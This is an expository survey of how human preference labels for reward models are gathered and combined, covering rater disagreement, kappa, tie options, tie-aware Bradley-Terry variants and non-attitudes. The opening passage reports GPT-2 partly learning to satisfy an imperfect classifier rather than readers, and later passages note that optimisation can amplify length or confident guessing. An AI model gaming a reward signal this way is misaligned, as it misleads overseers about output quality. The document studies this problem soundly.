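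The science fiction result is based on 300 sentences per model. The classifier recorded a fall of 19 points, while people recorded a fall of 8. One likely reason for the gap is that GPT-2 had partly learned to write sentences that the classifier accepts, whether or not readers would, as happens when any imperfect reward model guides training.

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, found that the classifier could be unreliable outside the comic *Goofus & Gallant*. They used the version trained only on the comic to guide agents through text-based games, and paid crowd workers to write three descriptions of each possible action. On average, the classifier leaned towards "normative" for shooting robbers and making fun of others, and towards "non-normative" for walking north, south, east or west. In a superhero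 game, one type of agent strongly preferred normative actions under two of the three sets of descriptions. Under the third, it mixed normative and non-normative actions because the classifier had reversed some of the labels, even though the actions were the same.

### Choosing among 27 principles

A normative label doesn't record which norm the rater had in mind. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, tried to collect the norm as well. They started from a published list of 54 human values and kept the 27 that an existing model detected in the comic's text. They then recruited 150 crowd workers from English-speaking countries and showed each of 400 comic panels, with its picture and caption, to three of them. Each worker chose the three principles that best described what the action upheld or violated. The researchers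 kept the most frequent choice as the label.

Fleiss's kappa was 0.54. If raters had used all 27 principles equally often, that would mean two raters agreed about 56 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent by chance. The exact meaning is uncertain because Fleiss's kappa is designed for one label per rater, and the researchers don't explain how they handled three labels. Even so, this is a respectable result for a choice among 27 overlapping options. By the calculation in the previous section, InstructGPT's screened raters had a kappa of about 0.45 when choosing between two responses.

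The researchers examined the disagreements and found that people interpreted the principles differently and that one action often fitted several. Finishing homework before watching television, for example, can count as being responsible or as being compliant. Raters who chose different principles for that panel may have disagreed only about which true description to put first.

Scattered labels are hard for a model to learn from, so Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to get more consistent ones. They gave it written descriptions of the pictures, told it whether each action followed or violated social norms, and asked it for two principles. They repeated the request five times and kept the most frequent answers. Repeating a question to the same model measures something like test-retest consistency, which can be high even if people would give different answers.

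They also asked people to check a sample of 100 panels. These reviewers accepted at least one of GPT-4o's two principles in 93 percent of cases and both in 61 percent. These figures cannot be compared with the kappa of 0.54, because the reviewers saw only the two principles the model had chosen, and approving a reasonable suggestion is much easier than independently picking the same one from a list of 27. The new labels are more uniform, but the check does not show that they describe the comic better than the crowd's labels did.

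### Inviting views and enforcing guidelines

Whether this kind of disagreement is a defect depends on what the labels are for. Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. A descriptive project encourages raters to give their own views, and the dataset becomes a detailed survey of what individuals believe, so a three-to-two vote shows how the raters' views differ. A prescriptive project writes one view into its guidelines and asks raters to apply it, so that a model can later apply the same view to new text. A three-to-two vote then means that somebody misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is unclear.

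Content moderation is a typical prescriptive task, according to *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023). A website that removes hateful posts needs one rule for everyone. If each rater applied their own definition, its decisions would depend on who read the post. But a researcher studying how different groups see the same post needs raters to use their own definitions, which a strict guideline would prevent.

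Röttger and colleagues advise dataset creators to choose one approach deliberately and document it. The story studies fall between the two approaches. Frazier and colleagues asked raters to use their own sense of what is surprising, as a descriptive project would, but then discarded contested events and treated the remaining labels as correct. The majority's intuition became an unwritten guideline. Raters who answer the question about surprise are also reporting what other people do, so they can answer accurately while rejecting the norm themselves.

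In an early study of preference labels, Christiano and colleagues (2017) used people's choices between short video clips to shape rewards for agents that play games. Intuition is safer there than in conversation, since a game usually has a goal that everyone watching can recognise, while "helpful" and "harmful" have no such shared goal. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, quote Anthropic's explanation of how it built its 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The company largely let crowd workers "use their own intuitions" to define the two terms, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be worth about as much as a smaller dataset with more checking.

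The wisdom of the crowd works best when people estimate something that has a true value, such as the weight of an ox, and their errors point in different directions. Raters who define "harmful" differently aren't estimating the same thing. If one counts rudeness as harm and another counts only physical danger, their combined labels mix the two definitions in proportions that depend on who signed up for the work. A reward model trained on the labels learns that mixture, even though nobody chose it. But a guideline from a single company would impose that company's definition on everyone, and could miss harms that raters from other backgrounds would notice.

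### What fuller instructions change

Developers who want higher agreement can rewrite the instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test for reward models that handle both images and text, was built this way. The researchers hired expert raters at 250 dollars an hour, and three judged each item. In pilot rounds, some raters marked responses as incorrect over details that they could not determine from the picture, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers therefore told raters to look for major errors and concentrate on what was objectively wrong. Raters were also told to count major omissions, so that a caption as empty as "this is a photo of a person" would fail.

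After these changes, the share of correctness judgements on which all three raters agreed rose from 0.61 to 0.75, which means agreement between pairs of raters rose from 74 to 83 percent. When the same raters compared two responses, agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75. Yasunaga and colleagues credit the new instructions, and they are probably right. But they revised the instructions over several pilots and did not randomly assign raters to the old and new versions, so practice and a different set of items may also have contributed.

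Agreement can also rise because raters change how often they use each label. Suppose raters flagged half of the responses under the old instructions. Pairwise agreement of 74 percent would give a kappa of 0.48. If the word "major" reduced the flagged share to 20 percent, chance agreement would rise from 50 to 68 percent, and the same kappa would produce unanimity of 0.75. The whole improvement could appear without raters getting any better at telling good responses from bad ones. Yasunaga and colleagues don't report how often raters flagged responses under each version, and the rule about omissions may have pushed the share up, so this is only a possibility.

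The new instructions also narrowed what raters counted as an error. If a response said the liquid was oil when nobody could tell from the picture, raters following the revised rules let it pass as too minor or too uncertain to count. That is sensible for a benchmark that needs clear right answers. But a reward model trained on these labels would get no signal against confident guesses about small details, and optimisation could make such guesses more common.

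Another approach still asks raters for an overall preference but has them score specific qualities first. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, randomly divided 200 pairs of responses to writing tasks into two groups. In one, three raters said which response they preferred. In the other, they first scored the responses on how well they followed the request and on expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic, and then gave an overall preference. Raters agreed more on the separate qualities than on a direct overall judgement. Scoring the qualities first also raised agreement on the final preference, by about 5 percentage points according to Quan. It slowed raters down by only about 10 percent, since they spent most of their time reading.

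Random assignment makes this a fairer test than a series of pilots, but the sample was small. With about 100 pairs in each group and agreement near 70 percent, chance could easily produce a difference of 5 points. If the gain is real, raters may have stopped overlooking faults in logic. The checklist may also have given everyone the same five considerations, so that a rater who would have preferred the funnier story gave less weight to humour. Either change would raise agreement, but only the first would make the labels a better measure of what readers want.

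A developer could find out whether new instructions improve the labels or only raise agreement by checking the labels against something outside the instructions. For factual questions, the developer could test whether the instructions make raters correct more often on items with known answers, much as Frazier and colleagues used the comic. For preferences, the test could be whether the new labels better predict which response ordinary users choose without a checklist. Neither Yasunaga and colleagues nor Quan reports such a test, so their results show that instructions can raise agreement, but not whether the labels improved.

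### When principles conflict

Even detailed guidelines leave some decisions to the rater, because two good rules can favour different answers. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. A chatbot should give accurate information, refer medical questions to experts and avoid causing needless anxiety. A reply that lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes may be accurate, but it will frighten the user. Raters who accept all three principles can still prefer different replies because they rank the principles differently, and a preference label doesn't record that ranking.

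Buyl and colleagues call this freedom "alignment discretion" and borrow ideas from legal theory, where scholars have long debated how much latitude judges should have. For each pair of responses, they check which one each principle favours. If at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, the principles are in consensus. If two principles favour different responses, they conflict, and the rater has to decide which matters more. If no principle favours either response, the principles cannot explain the rater's choice.

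They applied this to two public datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences. Neither came with a complete list of principles, so they used 21 from an earlier project that had gathered principles from the public, and had GPT-4o decide which response each principle favoured. When the principles agreed on a response, human raters had still chosen the other one in 28.9 percent of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent in the PKU data. Choosing at random would give 50 percent.

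Buyl and colleagues use a strong word when they call these choices arbitrary. Anthropic's raters had never seen the 21 principles, so they could not have deliberately followed or defied them. GPT-4o also makes mistakes and has its own tendencies. When the researchers asked GPT-4o which response was better overall, it contradicted the consensus less than 1 percent of the time, because GPT-4o had also produced the consensus. Part of the 28.9 percent therefore reflects differences between GPT-4o and people. The lower figure for PKU might be related to its more specific harm categories, but the two datasets also contain different prompts and responses.

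For conflicts, the researchers count how often a rater's choice sides with one principle against another, and turn the counts into a weight for each principle. They use the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model, with principles in place of responses:

P(side with principle 1 over principle 2) = σ(w₁ − w₂)

If raters side with "avoid harm" over "be helpful" in 73 percent of the cases where the two conflict, the gap between the two weights is about 1. The calculation recovers a ranking that nobody wrote down, which can then be compared with the ranking of a model trained on the raters' labels. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models could match the human ranking closely after training on human preferences. They were less confident that reinforcement learning then passes that ranking on to the chatbot.

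Three reward models trained on Anthropic's data contradicted the consensus in 21 to 23 percent of cases, less often than the human labels did. Some of the difference is probably due to individual carelessness, since random errors tend to average out in training. The contradictions that remain are harder to explain by carelessness. The models may have generalised badly, but they may also have learned a view that many raters shared and that the 21 principles, or GPT-4o's reading of them, left out.

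## What happens when raters may say they cannot decide?

A rater may prefer not to choose when two good principles conflict or when none favours either response. Some projects offer a cannot-decide option, such as "tie", "unsure" or "cannot compare", and others make raters pick a winner. The Bradley-Terry formula has only two outcomes, a win for A or a win for B, so a developer who collects undecided answers has to convert them, change the formula or throw them away.

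### What one button can hide

A rater may press "cannot decide" for several reasons. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and the rater must compare two replies. Both may give the same correct warning in different words, or both may be wrong. The question may be ambiguous, because the user didn't name the tablets and each reply suits a different kind. The rater may know nothing about medicines, or may be tired and unwilling to read two long answers for a few cents.

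The developer should respond differently to each of these states. If the replies are equally good, the reward model should give them equal scores. Equal scores also suit two bad replies, but the loss depends only on the difference between scores, so it can't capture that the chatbot should write neither. If the question is ambiguous, the developer should rewrite it. If the rater doesn't know enough to choose, the answer isn't evidence about the replies, since a pharmacist might firmly prefer one of them. If the rater wasn't trying, the developer should discard the answer and check that rater's other labels.

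Some pairs are nearly tied. In one pair from Anthropic's dataset, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, cite an analysis in which ten reward models scored this pair. On average, the chosen response scored 0.0027 higher, which corresponds to a 50.07 percent chance that a rater picks it.

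A shared "tie" also differs from a split vote because, as Xu and colleagues point out, raters who all answer "tie" agree with one another. They add that some options are roughly equal while others are incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. A small improvement to one option can distinguish the two cases. A rater who finds two recipes equally good will probably prefer one of them once a mistake in it is corrected. A rater who can't weigh a frank reply against a consoling one may still be unable to choose after a similar correction. A single tie button records the same answer from both raters.

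### What projects did with the answers

In a 2017 study, Christiano and colleagues let raters say that two short video clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. For an equally good pair, the researchers set the training target to one half for each clip. They left out the pairs that raters could not compare, so those responses did not influence the reward model.

Meta combined near-ties and uncertainty in a single grade for Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023. Raters picked a response and then graded how much better it was, and the weakest grade was "negligibly better or unsure". A rater who had compared two responses carefully and found them almost equal gave the same grade as one who hadn't understood them, and both had to pick a winner. For Llama 3, Meta again collected four grades. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues,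 2024), it treated the top two as identical and discarded comparisons with lower grades.

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots, has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Someone ranking the chatbots can count both as draws, but improving a chatbot requires the distinction, because "both are bad" votes identify prompts that neither chatbot handled well.

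Wang and colleagues removed the tie option when they built HelpSteer2-Preference. Raters chose among three strengths of preference in each direction. They could answer "Neither response is valid" if both responses were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless, but the researchers excluded those answers. Raters could also skip a task they felt unable to judge. Even so, 22 percent of the pairs had an average preference of zero after rounding, for instance when two raters slightly preferred the first response and a third slightly preferred the second. The researchers dropped these pairs too. They could not tell whether the raters had opposing preferences or had no preference and guessed.

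Category labels raise a similar problem. Peng and colleagues counted neutral sentences as normative because they found both kinds acceptable. Sentences about opening a door and repaying a debt both escaped the penalty, so GPT-2 could avoid it by producing only morally neutral text. The researchers noted that anyone who wanted only normative text could use a three-way classifier with a neutral category and adjust the rewards to match.

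### Three undecided votes out of ten

Suppose ten raters judge one pair. Five choose A, two choose B and three cannot decide. Dropping the undecided votes gives A five out of seven, or 71 percent, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of ln(5/2), about 0.92. If each undecided vote counts as half a vote for each side, A has 6.5 out of ten, or 65 percent, and the gap is ln(6.5/3.5), about 0.62.

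To train on half-votes, developers can use the ordinary loss with a target z that lies between 0 and 1:

Loss = −z log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − z) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

Here z is 1 for a vote for A, 0 for a vote for B and 0.5 for a tie. Liu, Pan and colleagues also allow values such as 0.75 for "slightly better". They suggest telling raters that this label means 75 percent of the population would prefer the response. This gives the label a numerical meaning, but raters must then predict other people's choices, much as raters in the story studies did when asked about surprising behaviour.

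Optimisation magnifies the difference between 0.92 and 0.62. With a penalty constant of 0.1, full optimisation would multiply the odds of A over B by about 9,500 at 0.92 and about 490 at 0.62.

Statisticians have also extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two such models. Rao and Kupper, who published theirs in 1967, had in mind judges whose senses are not sharp enough to detect a small difference. A judge perceives the gap with some random error and declares a tie unless the perceived gap passes a threshold α:

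P(A wins) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − α)

P(B wins) = σ(r(B) − r(A) − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

When α is 0, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Some researchers write the threshold as θ = exp(α). The shares in the example (50, 20 and 30 percent) fit exactly when the gap and α both equal ln 2, or about 0.69, so θ is 2. The gap is smaller than 0.92 because the threshold removes a larger fraction of B's wins than of A's. A would win 67 percent of the votes without the threshold and loses a quarter of those wins to ties, while B would win 33 percent and loses two-fifths. The five-to-two ratio among decided votes therefore overstates the difference between the responses.

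Davidson's model, from 1970, rests on the principle that allowing ties should not change the ratio of wins. The odds of A winning rather than B winning stay at exp(r(A) − r(B)). The probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

P(tie) = ν √(P(A wins) × P(B wins))

In the example, the gap is still 0.92, and ν is 0.3 / √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.95. Chen and colleagues write 2ν where this formula has ν, so in their notation the value is about 0.47.

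| Treatment of the undecided votes | Score gap | Tie parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.92 | none |
| Count them as half-votes | 0.62 | none |
| Rao-Kupper model | 0.69 | α = 0.69 (θ = 2) |
| Davidson model | 0.92 | ν = 0.95 |

On a single item, Davidson's model gives the same gap as dropping the undecided votes, but the results differ when the same ν is used for a whole dataset. Chen and colleagues set ν so that two equally good responses would tie half the time. With that value, the gap that best fits the example rises to about 1.24, because three ties in ten is fewer than the five expected from equally good responses. If two raters chose A, one chose B and seven were undecided, the same ν would give a gap of 0.40, compared with 0.69 after dropping the undecided votes.

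Both tie models fit the votes perfectly, so the votes alone can't show which gap is right. That depends on what the three undecided raters meant. If they would be happy with either response, a developer who wants to please the other seven can reasonably use 0.92. If the aim is to predict what all ten would do when forced to choose, and the undecided raters would split evenly, the right gap is 0.62. Neither model accounts for raters who lacked the knowledge to judge. With a fixed tie parameter, both treat every undecided answer as evidence that the responses are close.

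### Do raters use the option to save effort?

Wang and colleagues forced a choice to stop raters from avoiding a decision and to make them look harder at small differences. The worry is reasonable, since pressing "tie" takes no thought and is hard to prove wrong. But they did not compare raters who had a tie button with raters who lacked one, so they did not show that forcing a choice has this effect.

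Their data give the argument some support. Raters first scored each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. When the two scores were equal, the comparison still produced a consistent preference for one response in 45.5 percent of cases, and a tie button might have hidden some of those preferences. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers kept only the three most similar votes out of as many as five. If five raters each picked a response at random as "slightly better", at least three would always agree, so random votes could look consistent too.

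An older crowdsourcing task shows that raters don't always overuse the option. *Predicting the Relative Difficulty of Single Sentences With and Without Surrounding Context* (Schumacher, Frishkoff and colleagues, 2016) asked workers which of two sentences was harder to read, and offered "I don't know or can't decide" as an answer. Workers chose it in 2.2 percent of 4,200 decisions about isolated sentences and 2.0 percent of another 4,200 about sentences in a passage. The researchers scored these answers as draws.

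The conditions discouraged shirking, however. Workers had to get 85 percent of the test questions right and spend at least 25 seconds on each page of three questions. Schumacher and colleagues also removed workers who often disagreed with the most common answer, which could include people who often said they couldn't decide. And because they paired sentences from documents at different school grade levels, few pairs were likely to be real ties. The low rates show that a cannot-decide option can work with checks in place, but they are weak evidence of what unsupervised raters would do.

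Ties on Chatbot Arena seem to reflect more than laziness. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decided votes. Ties were more common when the decided votes were more evenly divided, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the winner's margin. Among the closest pairs, with margins of at most 0.1, the median tie rate was 21.1 percent. If visitors pressed the tie button only to save effort, the tie rate should not depend on how far apart the chatbots were. Some visitors may still do so, since a constant rate of careless ties across all pairs would not remove the correlation.

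The other objection to letting raters say they cannot decide is that it wastes data, because developers usually pay for undecided answers and then discard them. The discarded answers are mostly about close comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports that counting ties as half-votes makes the smallest margins even smaller, so dropping ties makes close contests look easier to settle than they are. Forcing a choice is one way to avoid the waste, but developers can also keep the ties and count them as half-votes.

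### What a forced choice records

When raters who have no preference must choose, the dataset records preferences they don't hold. Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that the Rao-Kupper model describes the raters and that raters who would have declared a tie pick a response at random. Under these assumptions, the Bradley-Terry model learns gaps that are too small. In the example with ten raters, a true gap of 0.69 becomes 0.62. This matches the result for half-votes, because three coin tosses give each side 1.5 votes on average. The gap can shrink by at most ln((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is about 0.22 when θ is 2.

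They tried to reverse this shrinkage in Anthropic's data, which contains no ties. With a very small language model, their correction raised accuracy on test pairs from 53.3 to 60.4 percent at the best value of θ they tried. The theory does not easily explain this gain, because the shrinkage they derive never changes which response scores higher.

Forcing raters to choose also produces noisier labels than letting them declare ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues give the example of a pair in which A has an 80 percent chance of winning a forced choice. If raters could declare ties, the average label would be the same if 60 percent chose A and 40 percent chose "same", counting a tie as half a win. The variance of the labels would fall from 0.16 to 0.06. They prove more generally that finer labels make a model less prone to fitting random noise, provided that adding options leaves the average label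 unchanged. If supporters of A were more willing than supporters of B to declare a tie, the average would change and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Raters who must choose without a clear preference may not choose at random. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won more often than the first, and most of the difference came from slight preferences. Raters slightly preferred the second response in 18.5 percent of pairs and the first in 14.8 percent. Those with no strong view may have tended to choose the response they read last. Wang and colleagues also suggest that stronger models could have written more of the second responses, and the separate helpfulness scores favoured the second response by a similar amount.

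Shuffling the order of the responses would cancel a habit of picking the last one, but not a habit of picking the longer or more confident one. If undecided raters rely on length or confidence, forcing them to choose systematically biases the labels toward those traits.

### Does training with ties help?

Researchers have mostly studied undecided answers using artificial ties, so the results can't show how well a reward model would learn from real ones, which raters may give because two outputs seem equally good, because they don't know which is better, or because they aren't paying attention. Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They treated the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries, they used a trained model to pick out close pairs from an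 existing dataset of human preferences.

Chen and colleagues trained language models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model because it scores a response by how much training has raised its probability. Ordinary DPO needs a winner in every pair, so they counted the translation with the slightly higher score as the winner of each tied pair, much as a forced choice would. Adding these pairs made the models worse. When they labelled the same pairs as ties and used the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula, adding them no longer made the models worse. The best of these models performed about as well as models trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the original language model.

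Ties made a larger difference to the scores. For tied translations, a model trained only on clear pairs produced score gaps that averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so it strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations. Training with ties under the Rao-Kupper formula reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. When Chen and colleagues used the scores to sort new pairs into clear and tied, training with ties raised the share of tied pairs identified correctly from 33.1 to 71.7 percent but lowered the share of clear pairs identified correctly from 87.1 to 74.5 percent.

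Liu, Ge and Zhu used two AI systems in place of raters and asked each whether the responses in Anthropic's pairs were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553, so the number of ties depended heavily on the labeller. Both numbers were too small to affect training on the full dataset, so the researchers trained on mixtures with a higher share of ties.

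With Llama 3 as labeller and Qwen2 as judge, the model trained with the Rao-Kupper formula beat ordinary DPO whenever more than a fifth of the pairs were ties. It did slightly worse with the roles reversed. Liu, Ge and Zhu suspect this is because Qwen2 labelled too many pairs as ties.

Liu, Pan and colleagues held the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. They found that a certain proportion of ties improved reward models. This is a stricter test than adding ties to an existing dataset, because each tie replaced a decided pair.

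A more recent experiment found almost no effect. *RENEW* (2026) describes models that learn to predict what happens in puzzles such as Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A program compared pairs of predictions with the true outcome and declared a tie when their errors were identical. On Sokoban, giving ties a target of 0.5 instead of dropping them lowered the final error from 0.115 to 0.086 under one training method and raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 under another. The margins of error overlapped in both cases. Because the ties were exact and did not reflect a rater's fatigue or confusion, this was a fair test of whether half-votes help.

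Ties can also correct a reward model's bad habits, and for this purpose developers can manufacture them. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, take a preferred response, change a feature that should not affect its quality while leaving the substance roughly the same, and label the two versions as a tie. If a model has learned to favour long answers, for example, it will score a padded version above the original. The loss on a tie is lowest when the scores are equal, so training pushes them together. The strength of the push depends on the gap m between the two scores:

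push = ½ tanh(m / 2)

This is about 0.38 for a gap of 2, about 0.05 for a gap of 0.2, and zero when the scores already match. Moya and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the ties with the largest gaps. In their tests, which included large language models, a set chosen this way reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger random set.

The same approach might help with the confident tone that misled raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues. A developer could write a confident and a cautious version of the same answer and label them as a tie. But somebody has to decide which features are irrelevant. If many users do want shorter answers, ties between long and short versions would weaken a preference that the reward model should learn.

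## Why do raters disagree?

Developers need to know why raters disagree before they can decide whether to correct raters' taste for long answers or respect it. In one pair of responses from MultiPref, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Suppose three raters choose the long response and one chooses the short one. The rater who chose the short one may have clicked without reading. The question may be ambiguous, since the user might want a recommendation or help thinking it through. The rater may like short answers. Or the rater may have had no settled preference and picked one because the task required it.

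### Telling the explanations apart

One vote looks the same in all four cases, so a researcher needs some further observation.

| Explanation | What a researcher would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Carelessness | The rater also gets items with an obvious answer wrong, or answers too fast to have read them |
| Ambiguous item or question | Votes converge once someone clarifies the prompt or the instructions |
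| Stable difference in taste or values | The rater gives the same answer later, chooses the same way on similar items, and still differs from others after the clarification |
| No settled preference | The rater passes the obvious items but changes sides when the same item returns, or when only its wording or order changes |

Asking raters to judge the same pair again in a later session helps distinguish lasting differences between raters from wavering by individuals, which votes from a single session can't do. Suppose 80 percent of votes on a pair go to response A. If four-fifths of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, two different raters agree 68 percent of the time, but a rater who sees the pair again always makes the same choice. If every rater instead has an 80 percent chance of picking A on any given day, the agreement rate is 68 percent both between two raters and between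 one rater's answers on two days. So if raters match their own earlier choices more often than they match each other's on the same items, that is evidence of lasting differences between them.

Raters who each answer consistently may still disagree because they understand the question differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Their disagreement looks like a difference in taste, but a clearer question might lead them to agree.

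### Ten reasons for a split vote

Most preference datasets contain no repeated items, but researchers can still read the pairs that raters disagreed on and look for reasons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Diverging Preferences*, after arranging the release of individual votes from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs, choosing a response or a tie and marking any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores to preferences, treating a difference of 1 as slight and anything larger as significant.

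A pair counted as divided if raters preferred different responses and at least one of the preferences was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39 percent of the pairs were divided, compared with 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Kappa, weighted by the size of the disagreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then tested the scheme by coding another 50 pairs from each dataset. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because a disagreement could have several causes.

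| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The responses follow different reasonable readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
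| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

One prompt in the underspecified class asks the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response describes what a database server does, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. In a pair about Schrödinger's cat, the responses suit readers with different levels of knowledge, so raters with different backgrounds may reasonably prefer different ones.

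Style accounts for the largest share of disagreements in both datasets. Disputes about safety and two kinds of refusal appear only in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The shares are uncertain. With 50 to 100 coded pairs, a share of 20 percent has a margin of error of about 8 to 11 points. The coders also disagreed among themselves, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement.

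Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste causes most disagreement and that rater error causes much less. Their coding is better evidence that taste matters than that error is rare. The "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, which some raters notice and others miss or forgive. No category covers a rater who didn't read the responses. Two answers to an open question nearly always differ in length or layout, so a careless vote on the necklace pair would probably be coded as a dispute about verbosity. Xu and colleagues cite the study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the divided cases, but the coding did not measure that kind of error.

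Coding a set of unanimous pairs in the same way would strengthen the evidence. If large differences in length were just as common in those pairs, length alone could not explain why raters disagreed on the others.

### Reward models and divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can detect pairs of responses that divide raters. They trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset, once on the majority's choice and once on every individual vote, and recorded the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher.

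| Training labels | Agreed pairs | Divided pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority choice | 0.786 | 0.798 |
| MultiPref, every vote | 0.669 | 0.663 |
| HelpSteer2, majority choice | 0.751 | 0.722 |
| HelpSteer2, every vote | 0.718 | 0.678 |

In agreed pairs, no rater preferred the response that the majority rejected. The models favored one response almost as strongly in divided pairs as in agreed pairs, and in one case slightly more strongly. In MultiPref pairs where raters had significant preferences for opposite responses, the model trained on majority choices favored one response even more strongly, at 0.820.

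This result is unsurprising with majority labels, because a three-to-one vote and a unanimous vote become the same label. Training on every vote should have helped, because a model that matched the vote shares would predict nearly 1 for unanimous pairs, 0.75 for three-to-one splits and 0.5 for even splits. But the MultiPref model averaged about two-thirds on both agreed and divided pairs. That is sensible for many divided pairs, so much of the failure is that the model was no more confident when raters agreed.

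A second test used the gap between two scores to identify divided pairs. Given one agreed and one divided pair chosen at random, it treated the pair with the smaller gap as the divided one. With the Bradley-Terry models, this was correct 44 to 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that also predict how widely opinions vary identified the divided pair 55 to 65 percent of the time.

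This may be partly because the features that divide raters also help to predict the majority. If most raters prefer detailed answers, a reward model will score a much longer answer much higher, whether the minority who prefer short answers are few or nearly half of the raters. Optimisation would then push a chatbot towards the longer answer in both cases.

The same problem affects tests of finished chatbots. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it picked a winner in 74 percent of the MultiPref pairs that divided raters and 73 percent of those on which raters agreed. In a separate benchmark, they found six ambiguous prompts where a chatbot had asked the user for clarification, and that reply lost in five of them.

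### Is there a preference to measure?

If some votes express no preference, a reward model that represented every split between raters perfectly would still be wrong. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers must examine whether votes express preferences before deciding how to combine them. RLHF assumes that people have preferences about the responses, that the labelling task captures them, and that combining the labels recovers the right signal. Most of the debate about disagreement concerns the last assumption. Even a proposal to give each rater a personal reward model assumes that the rater has stable preferences.

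The argument draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later experiments showed that people also form preferences when asked. They may choose A over B but then rate B higher, or respond differently to "90 percent survival" and "10 percent mortality".

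Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types. They recommend that developers exclude or downweight non-attitudes, improve the question where people construct a preference from whatever stands out, and fix the task where it confused raters. Only genuine preferences would serve as an ordinary training signal. The researchers accept that comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad response usually produce genuine preferences, but they are concerned about value-laden judgements such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

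One analysis of PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a scale up to 100, compared 683 pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same person. In 136 of the pairs (20 percent), the scores were at least 15 points apart. However, in 71 of those 136 pairs the prompt or the response was not identical, so the rater may have had a reason for the different scores. An appendix to the analysis gives a rate of 55 percent at the same similarity threshold, from a much larger set of pairs, so the true rate is unclear.

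In 44 cases, the same person gave different scores to an identical prompt and response from the same model. One rater gave a routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as effects of the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. They attribute one rater's scores of 87 and then 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model to a constructed preference. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind.

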